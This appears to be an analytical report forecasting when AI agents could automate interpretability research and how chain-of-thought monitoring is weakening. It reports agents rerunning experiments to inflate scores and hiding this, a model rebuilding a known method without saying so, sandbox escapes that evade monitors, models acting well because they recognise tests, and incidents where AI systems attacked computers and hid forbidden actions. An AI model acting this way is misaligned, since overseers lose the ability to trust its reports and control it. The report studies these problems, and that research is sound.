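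Progress on some interpretability problems can be scored, for example by how accurately an SAE reconstructs a model's activity or how well a description predicts a neuron's behaviour. Agents could probably improve on current methods by these measures within a year. But a better score doesn't always mean a more useful method. Agents told to improve SAE reconstruction in 2024 would have sooner reached the same dead end as Google DeepMind's team.

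### Choosing the next experiment

Research also depends on deciding what to try next, and agents have improved quickly at this. In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) had Claude Opus 5.5 design experiments and draw conclusions on eight open-ended AI research tasks, while a fixed coding agent ran the experiments. This separates the quality of its decisions from its programming skill. Opus 5.5 used experimental compute 2.3 times as efficiently as the best attempt on each task by any of 24 recruited experts.

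That is a demanding comparison because it uses the best of several experts rather than a typical one. Efficiency had doubled about every three months since December 2025. At that rate, models would have matched the best experts about four months before reaching Opus 5.5's result. If the same is true in interpretability, people won't keep an advantage at choosing experiments for long. However, measuring efficiency in TasteVal required someone to first set the task and decide what counted as progress.

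Models seem weaker at judging which projects are worth doing. In a separate Anthropic test called TASTE, a model sees 92 pairs of AI safety research proposals and has to pick the one in each pair that experienced researchers preferred. Other researchers agree with those choices about 77% of the time. Claude Fable 5 agreed at most 60% of the time, and guessing would give 50%. The experts' own judgements were noisy, since their first ratings predicted those of other researchers barely better than chance. The test measures agreement with experts, who may be wrong about which projects would succeed.

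In another Anthropic test, Claude proposed the next step at difficult points in real research sessions. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*, Claude's choices held up against the researchers' in 51% of cases in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026. People may choose less well than usual at such points, so the result could overstate Claude's ability, but the improvement over five months is large.

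### Open questions without a score

Agents have done much worse when they had to come up with the idea, test it and decide whether it worked. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test in which the research group Epoch AI asked agents to invent a training technique as good as one in a recent human paper they had never seen. The human method, SDPO, has a model teach itself from its earlier mistakes. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 each had 3,000 hours of GPU time and no internet access.

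Sol's method achieved 15% of SDPO's gain after an adjustment for how much it slowed training (35% on a more generous reading), and it apparently did so by copying older techniques. Fable 5's method brought no improvement. Both models reran almost identical experiments to get a better score by chance, and their reasoning showed that they knew this would inflate the results. Fable 5 mentioned the reruns only in passing, and Sol didn't mention them.

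Newer models that probably had the SDPO paper in their training data did better but still fell short. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score by partly rebuilding SDPO, without saying so. Fable 5.1 started to implement it but gave up after several poor results. So even models that probably knew the idea struggled to make it work.

Epoch AI's choice of examples favored humans, whereas Anthropic's favored agents. Anthropic compared the best of about 150 agent attempts with human ideas that nobody had a chance to improve. Epoch AI compared a few agent attempts with SDPO, a human method that had already succeeded. Most researchers given the same GPU time wouldn't have discovered SDPO either. The agents' ability probably lies between the two results, but closer to Epoch AI's for new paradigms, which nobody can find by gradually improving a benchmark score. Prime Intellect also found no fundamentally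 new methods when it had agents compete to speed up the training of a small model, although that task had a clear score.

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents questions from two unpublished conference papers and had members of each paper's team grade the answers. One question, which is close to interpretability, was how a language model's personas are structured and how far people can control them. The other was how to detect when a model for tabular data receives unfamiliar inputs. An agent built on Claude Opus 4.8 had six days for each question, $3,000 to spend on running the model, and GPU time for experiments.

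The agent did all the engineering without help, but the graders scored its papers 2 out of 6 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections. Conference reviews are unreliable, and the graders knew that an AI had written the papers and may have preferred their own approach. But the faults they identified were basic. The agent drew conclusions that didn't follow from its evidence, and it presented negative results as real findings when its tests were too small to support them.

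The agent's initial ideas closely resembled the human teams' own, so they were not the main problem. It tested them on small or artificial datasets, abandoned its most ambitious goals within ten hours, and finished with more than half of its model budget unspent. Automated reviewers pointed out many of the faults that the experts later found, but the agent added caveats to the paper instead of changing the research. A repeat of one project with GPT-5.6 Sol produced nearly all the same failures.

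This helps explain why starting from human ideas made no difference in Anthropic's study. Agents can already suggest reasonable directions. The agents in the study by Kirgis and colleagues lacked the judgement to recognise when their evidence was inadequate and start again. Anthropic's agents didn't need that judgement, because they could see from a benchmark when a method had failed. An hour of an expert's time is probably more useful halfway through an interpretability project than at the beginning.

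Models' weakness at designing evaluations matters even more for interpretability. In one test from METR's November 2026 update, METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI, and its staff judged none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also fell short of people at scoring philosophical arguments. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported that the capabilities relevant to AI R&D are also becoming harder to measure. Interpretability is short of good tests, so if agents can't design them, people will have to do it for some time.

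### What the laboratories report

AI companies can see how much research agents do in practice, but they measure it in different ways.

| Company | Reported figure | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Agents completed 46% of two- to four-hour research tasks unaided in October 2026, up from 23% in March | Covers only tasks that people gave to agents |
| Anthropic | Claude led 26% of research and development work in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February | Anthropic's own models supplied the ratings |
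| Google DeepMind | No significant speed-up by October 2026, and people had to steer or contribute to 88% of code changes | One of its leaders has since given a different impression |

OpenAI's average hides large differences between tasks. Its agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs but only 25% at writing code that serves models to users. A single date for automating interpretability could be misleading in the same way.

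Anthropic's figure, from a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, rose remarkably fast, but leading a quarter of the work speeds up research much less than one might expect. If agents do a share p of the work instantly and the rest takes as long as before, research becomes

1 / (1 − p)

times as fast. With p = 0.26, that is 1.35 times. Agents also help with work that they don't lead, so the true figure could be higher. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) quotes the company's August risk report as saying that research was significantly faster but not yet twice as fast. By November, as Newsroom America reported, an outside assessment suggested that AI might be doubling the pace of progress at Anthropic. The assessment is difficult to evaluate, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that its assessors found most informative. In METR's *Independent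 Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the assessors add that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations.

Anthropic has also described a much larger role for Claude. According to a June 2026 report in The Decoder, the company said Claude could handle incremental work between major paradigm shifts, with people making only a single-digit percentage of decisions about direction. This can be consistent with the 26% figure if most such decisions are small. Choosing the paradigm counts as only one or two decisions, but it may determine whether the others were worth making.

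Google DeepMind's statements are harder to reconcile. In October, the company said that its internal capability index had risen at a steady rate, and it credited Gemini 4 Argon's above-trend score to more compute and better organisation (Decrypt, *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*). In an interview published in late November, Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of its leaders, called recursive self-improvement (AI helping to build its successors) a major factor in recent gains. Both statements could be true if AI contributed a lot while other sources of progress slowed down. But the October statement deserves more weight than a general remark in an interview, because it rests on an index and a count of code changes.

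### From general AI research to interpretability

These results are a good guide to the parts of interpretability that resemble other AI research. Interpretability agents use the same software and run the same kinds of experiment as other AI research agents, and they make similar errors, such as misreading measurements and stopping too early.

Agents' progress in general AI research probably overstates how soon they can lead open-ended interpretability work. Researchers can measure whether a new training method improves a model, but in interpretability they may have to decide what a good explanation is before looking for one. Companies also have more reason to train their models for capabilities research than for interpretability. According to the 2025 proposal, they will still spend something on interpretability, since it could help them get more out of their models, but this would favour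 methods that raise performance over methods that reveal what a model is hiding.

The following dates are rough judgements based on this evidence.

| Part of interpretability research | Closest evidence | When agents could do most of it |
|---|---|---|
| Running, repeating and labelling experiments | Kirgis and colleagues (engineering), OpenAI's internal tasks | 2026 to 2027 |
| Improving a method that has trusted scores | Chen and colleagues | 2027 |
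| Taking a set question to an answer that experts accept | TasteVal, Kirgis and colleagues (grades) | 2027 to 2029 |
| Developing a new paradigm | Time horizons, Owen and Bye | 2028 to 2032 |

The automation date is when agents can do most interpretability research, including the first three rows and perhaps part of the fourth. A reasonable central estimate is late 2028 or early 2029, with perhaps a one-in-four chance of a date after 2031. The date could be earlier if agents learn to recognise weak evidence as quickly as they learned to choose experiments.

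But agents could do most of the research and still fall short of the output assumed earlier. By the formula for speed-ups, agents that do 60% of the work make the team only 2.5 times as productive. They have to do 90% to make it ten times as productive, and about 97% to make it thirty times. The last few per cent will probably be checking results and deciding what to study, so agents may do most of the work well before they make the team ten or thirty times as productive.

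A short delay in automation can also greatly reduce the amount of useful work. In the earlier example, automation arrived after two years and people needed the results after three. If automation arrives after two and a half years instead, the agents' contribution halves from 3 team-years to 1.5, while the human contribution rises only from 1 to 1.25. The useful total falls from 4 team-years to 2.75.

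## What safety work needs before automation matures

If agents take over most interpretability research in late 2028 or early 2029, people will have to do any interpretability research that safety decisions need before then, with some help from weaker agents. Those decisions come at different times. A company whose model has just broken into a real system wants to know why before it happens again. Decisions about releasing new models come every few months. And before AI agents do most of the research on AI safety, somebody has to decide whether they are trustworthy enough to do it.

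When the date of need comes first, the formula gives U = e·D, so a team that waits (e = 0) has nothing to offer. How often the need comes first depends on how well developers can manage without looking inside their models. Developers now rely heavily on reading what their models write.

### Written reasoning as a warning system

The leading models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer or act. Developers commonly have a second model check this reasoning against the first model's actions and flag anything that looks wrong. The UK AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* (2026) defines an AI system's monitorability as how well people can tell what it is doing, and whether it is working as intended, from its actions, outputs and other evidence.

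Written reasoning is informative because a language model does a limited amount of computation for each word it produces. On a hard problem, it usually has to write down intermediate results and read them back, so a monitor can read them too. A model that can do more computation per word needs to write down less.

Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025), in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, called models' written reasoning a unique but fragile opportunity for safety, and asked developers to consider how their decisions would affect it. The first measurements were fairly reassuring. *Monitoring Monitorability* found that the best models were generally, though not perfectly, monitorable, and that monitors that read the reasoning did better than those that saw only actions. In March 2026 OpenAI reported that models were surprisingly bad at controlling the content of their reasoning when told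 to, and that their control got worse with more post-training (the stages after a model has learned to predict text) and with more time to think.

The latest results are worse. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), published on 2 December, describes tests of new models before their release. 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report, gives the main figures. Without writing any working, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, whereas the best earlier model managed problems that would take about 6 minutes. Recent models were also better at leaving specified content out of their reasoning when explicitly instructed to, although they struggled to keep this up over tens of thousands of words. AISI has no figures for how often models leave content out in ordinary use.

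The length of the mathematics problems a model can solve without writing out its reasoning is an imperfect measure of danger. Deciding to hide a mistake takes little computation, so models could already have made some bad decisions without writing them down when the limit was 6 minutes. The increase to 40 minutes matters more for elaborate plans, which models previously could work out only in writing.

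Watching actions alone is a poor substitute. AISI told models to try to escape simulated sandboxes, which restrict what a model can reach, while a monitor checked their actions but not their reasoning. In the weakest sandbox, 45% of Claude Mythos 5.2's attempts succeeded without setting off an alarm, compared with less than 15% for earlier models and 32% for a newer model that AISI doesn't identify. The 45% excludes runs in which Mythos 5.2 refused to try, which were 64% of the total. If it refused equally often in this sandbox, about 16% of all its runs there ended in an unnoticed escape (0.36 × 0.45). AISI tested a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 with its safeguards switched off. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that needed the most complicated actions.

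AISI still considers monitoring useful, but it sees no sign that the trend will reverse by itself. It says other methods cannot yet fully replace readable reasoning. Its researchers had predicted part of this trend. In May 2026, Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues used 25 expert interviews in *Loss of Oversight* to assess how people's ability to oversee AI might erode. By December, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) reported in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that many of the properties they were tracking had weakened, some faster than they had expected.

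### Why the trend will probably continue

Jeffrey Wang, Low and colleagues (2026), in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, looked for the causes at OpenAI. They used two stand-ins for monitorability: how much a model can do without written reasoning, and how well it can control what it writes. The first improved with some changes in architecture and with lower perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text:

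perplexity = e^L

where L is the average loss per token. A model that always gives the right next token a probability of one in four has a perplexity of 4. The second stand-in, control over the reasoning, can increase with reinforcement learning (training that rewards successful behaviour) and with training on text that other models have produced. OpenAI's March result had pointed the other way, since more post-training then went with less control.

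Jeffrey Wang and his colleagues call both stand-ins imperfect, because a model that could reason silently might still write everything down. But they expect monitoring to get harder as models become more intelligent, and the perplexity result is a good reason to agree. Lower perplexity is one of the main reasons developers train larger models, so they can't avoid making monitoring harder without giving up much of the progress they want. In *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, draganover (2026) collects further evidence for the link and asks all the leading companies to publish both numbers for their models.

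Part of the jump from 6 minutes to 40 may come from GPT-6 Astra's architecture. draganover cites a press report that the model is a looped transformer, which passes its activity through the same layers several times before producing each word. If the report is right, other companies could choose not to copy this design, though their models would perform somewhat worse.

Developers may also be able to train models to write more informative reasoning. Bakker and Anwar (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, describe an extra training stage that rewards a model when its reasoning R is informative about its own output Y. They measure this by mutual information,

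I(R; Y) = H(Y) − H(Y | R)

where H(Y) is the uncertainty about the output before anyone reads the reasoning, and H(Y | R) is the uncertainty that remains afterwards. Suppose a model deletes a file half the time. The uncertainty is then one bit. If the reasoning always makes clear which way the model will go, it removes the whole bit, and if the reasoning reads the same in both cases, it removes nothing.

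Bakker and Anwar tried this on three model organisms whose reasoning had become less informative for different reasons, and monitoring improved in all three. The method also helped monitors predict unsafe answers from models that nobody had tampered with. This is good evidence that the decline is partly reversible. However, the method rewards reasoning that predicts what the model does, even if it doesn't reveal why. A model could earn the reward by saying that it will delete a file and giving a false reason. Nobody has shown that the method works on a model as capable as GPT-6 Astra.

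So some kind of replacement for written reasoning will probably be needed soon, but the evidence doesn't show exactly when. One outside commentator on GPT-6 Astra thinks it very likely that within a year written reasoning will no longer serve the purpose companies now use it for. That is a guess, and AISI's results show a gradual decline, but automated interpretability agents could be expected in time only if the guess is too early by more than a year.

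### Anthropic's reasons for changing course

Anthropic's interpretability team has built its new plans around this worry and favours work that should help safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Lindsey says the team found in its own tests that Claude Mythos 5.2 was much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and that OpenAI reported a similar decline in monitorability between GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra. If black-box monitoring is weakening, developers have a greater need for methods that inspect a model's activity directly.

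The team has also had to investigate real incidents. Claude and other systems have attacked real people's computers and tried to cover up actions they were not allowed to take. Explaining such an incident often requires knowing what the model was working out when it acted, or which part of its context drove the decision. Lindsey considers these natural questions for interpretability, and the company needs answers it can explain to the public. A third reason is to anticipate how future training will affect a model's behaviour.

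According to 新浪网's *深度解读｜Anthropic可解释性研究转向* (2026), a Chinese commentary on the update, the investigators change the context, rerun the model many times, examine its activity and look for the components responsible. AI research agents have made some initial progress on the last step, finding components connected with certain alignment problems. So the agents are already helping with urgent work, at the stage most similar to what interpretability agents have done well elsewhere. People still choose which incident to investigate and decide whether the explanation is adequate.

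The commentary also reports that Anthropic does not consider its white-box methods reliable enough to be a main defence, although they can catch problems that black-box monitoring misses. The need for such tools is urgent, but most white-box tools added little in the auditing experiments described earlier. Funders have to weigh interpretability against other responses to the same need, including the training method that Bakker and Anwar propose.

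The white-box methods closest to everyday use are simple. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes an internal monitoring system with activation probes, small classifiers that read a model's activity, in its first layer. A model then reviews what the probes flag, followed by agents that investigate further and finally people. OpenAI has also shown interest in more ambitious research. The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye* reported that the company held talks with Goodfire about an acquisition or partnership, during which OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, was particularly interested in Cammarata's work on neurons.

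Anthropic has also kept doing some basic science. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, draw on the idea that only a small part of the human brain's activity is available for deliberate thought and speech. They argue that language models have developed a similar division, in which a model can report and reason with a privileged set of internal patterns, while a much larger amount of processing happens automatically. Their technique identifies the concepts a model is ready to put into words at each moment, including some that never appear in its output.

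This general research into how models think produced something a monitor could use once written reasoning becomes less informative. Useful and foundational work are often harder to separate than they appear in a budget.

### Google DeepMind's earlier change

Google DeepMind's interpretability team had announced its own change a year before, on 1 December 2025. The main example in *A pragmatic vision for interpretability* is the steering of Claude Sonnet 4.5, discussed earlier as a case where SAEs did no better than a simpler method. Neel Nanda also opened a talk about the change, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, with this example.

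Sonnet 4.5 had scored 0% for misbehaviour because it recognised Anthropic's tests and chose the most ethical action in order to pass. The rate rose to about 8% when Lindsey's team changed the model's activity h during the tests,

h′ = h − βv

where v is a direction that represents awareness of being tested and β sets how much of it to remove. A common way to find such a direction is to average the model's activity on texts that look like tests, do the same for texts that don't, and subtract one average from the other.

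The DeepMind team describes this as a partial fix, so the true rate could be higher than 8%. It could also be lower, because steering disturbs a model and may have caused some of the misbehaviour. But even a rough estimate was much more useful than a zero the company had no reason to believe. The researchers got the estimate without knowing how Sonnet 4.5 works as a whole, and they needed it before the release.

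The need has grown since, because tests that rely on behaviour alone become harder to trust as models get better at recognising tests. In one of AISI's alignment tests, an early version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an evaluation in 96% of cases.

Cases like this are why the DeepMind team uses proxy tasks. The team checks a proposed task by asking whether success would convince them that they had moved closer to their larger goal. They also prefer the simplest method that might work. They allow projects that begin from curiosity, but expect them to be tested practically before long.

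The two companies' plans differ more than their dates and headlines suggest. The DeepMind team doesn't mind whether its work still counts as interpretability, while Anthropic's team is still mainly trying to read models' internals, but on a shorter deadline. Neither team has declared full reverse-engineering a worthless goal. The DeepMind team says it can't rule out that this would succeed with enough time and investment, and it doesn't want everyone else to stop trying.

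### Whether useful work crowds out discovery

Richard Ngo, an AI safety researcher who works on theories of agency, objected to the reasoning behind DeepMind's change. He thinks important discoveries come more often from open-ended curiosity than from choosing work by its expected impact or by whether it will be useful within ten years. He asks readers to imagine Newton or Darwin trying to predict how their theories would change the world before they had come up with those theories.

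Ngo's broader complaint was that much of AI safety has settled for small improvements and stopped trying to understand intelligence. He thought some older researchers had knowingly given up on that goal, while newer ones might never learn that anyone had pursued it. He later clarified that he mainly meant parts of the field other than DeepMind, whose approach he considered more principled.

One person replied that many researchers have not given up, that they believe a series of modest measures can greatly reduce the risk, and that nearly all progress happens this way. Another agreed, and said he didn't know whether a large change of paradigm would reduce the risk even more or waste a great deal of time. A third pointed out that open-ended curiosity helped create powerful AI, so following it is not automatically safe. Ngo answered that AI researchers did try to understand thinking in the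 field's first decades, and that deep learning took off when they put this aside to chase measurable results.

Newton and Darwin are also poor evidence for how well curiosity usually works, since nobody remembers the curious people who found nothing. A more relevant example is the DeepMind team that spent a year on SAEs hoping for a general discovery. By its own account, the team learned little until it tried practical tasks. One commenter made a similar point by citing the philosopher Thomas Kuhn, who argued that a scientific paradigm gains its status by solving a few problems that people in the field regard as acute. On this view, researchers show a discovery's value by using it on proxy tasks.

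But interpretability also has an example in Ngo's favour. Cammarata's case against superposition began with a doubt about a car detector in an old image model, and it is hard to think of a proxy task that would have led him to re-examine it. Ngo objected to a ten-year horizon, so his objection applies more strongly to Anthropic's, which is 18 months at most. The whole field would be making a serious mistake if it adopted an 18-month horizon, though the choice is easier to defend for one team with privileged access to the models that cause the incidents.

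A deep discovery usually takes decades to become useful, which is too long if the need is urgent. Agents could shorten that delay a great deal, because working out the consequences of an idea is much closer to what they do well than having the idea. The 2025 debate mostly left out this possibility. A person who made such a discovery in 2027 might see it in use by 2029. That makes curiosity-driven human work more valuable than it would be without agents, provided the agents don't make the discovery themselves at about the same time.

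### Use now, foundations later

Anthropic's new horizon ends in June 2028, a few months before the central estimate for automation, but the dates alone don't show that Anthropic is waiting for automation. A team that expected agents to take over in 2029 might choose that horizon because it could leave slower work to them, but a team worried only about current models would choose the same one. The reasons Lindsey puts first are about models that already exist.

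These moves clearly count against postponing all the work. They give more support to the third position from the start of the debate, which is to spend now on what is useful and leave the foundations for later. An example shows how much this position depends on its assumptions. Suppose automation arrives in two years, and results matter equally one year from now, when only people can supply them, and three years from now, after agents have worked for a year. As before, c = 0.5, v = 0.3 and s = 10. The table shows useful results in team-years.

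| How the team spends the two years | Early need | Later need | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waiting | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| Foundations in both years | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| Urgent uses in the first year, then waiting | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| Urgent uses in the first year, then foundations | 1 | 3.5 | 4.5 |

Urgent work does well here because people use all of it immediately, whereas half of the foundational work goes out of date before the agents arrive. But the advantage is small. If giving up one year of foundational work lowered the verified share from 0.3 to 0.25, the agents' contribution would fall by half a team-year, and the last plan would be no better than two years of foundational work. How likely that drop is depends on what the urgent work consists of. Investigating a real incident trains people to judge explanations and can leave a solved case for testing agents, while patching one monitor for one model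 does neither.

Leaving all foundational work to agents is also risky because they will probably learn to develop new paradigms last, perhaps as late as 2032, and misleading human theories could set them back. Urgent work depends on earlier foundational research. Steering, for example, relies on the finding that models represent many concepts as directions, which researchers were studying well before anyone needed it for Sonnet 4.5. If nobody does new foundational research, applied teams could run short of new methods before agents can supply any.

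The companies' choices are weak evidence about which plan is best. Anthropic and Google DeepMind reached similar conclusions, but these may be less independent than they seem, because DeepMind's leading example was the work of Lindsey's team. Both companies also have products to release and incidents to explain, which would push their researchers towards short-term work even if long-term work were more valuable to everyone else. Neither has published a comparison of its team's results under the new strategy with what the old one would have produced.

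Only the developers of Claude and Gemini can inspect those models' internals during training or read the full record of an incident, so urgent work suits them particularly well. A university group with open models and no release dates can contribute much less to urgent work, and it gives up less by working on foundations instead. A funder who applied Anthropic's priorities to such a group would be paying it for work that Anthropic can do better.
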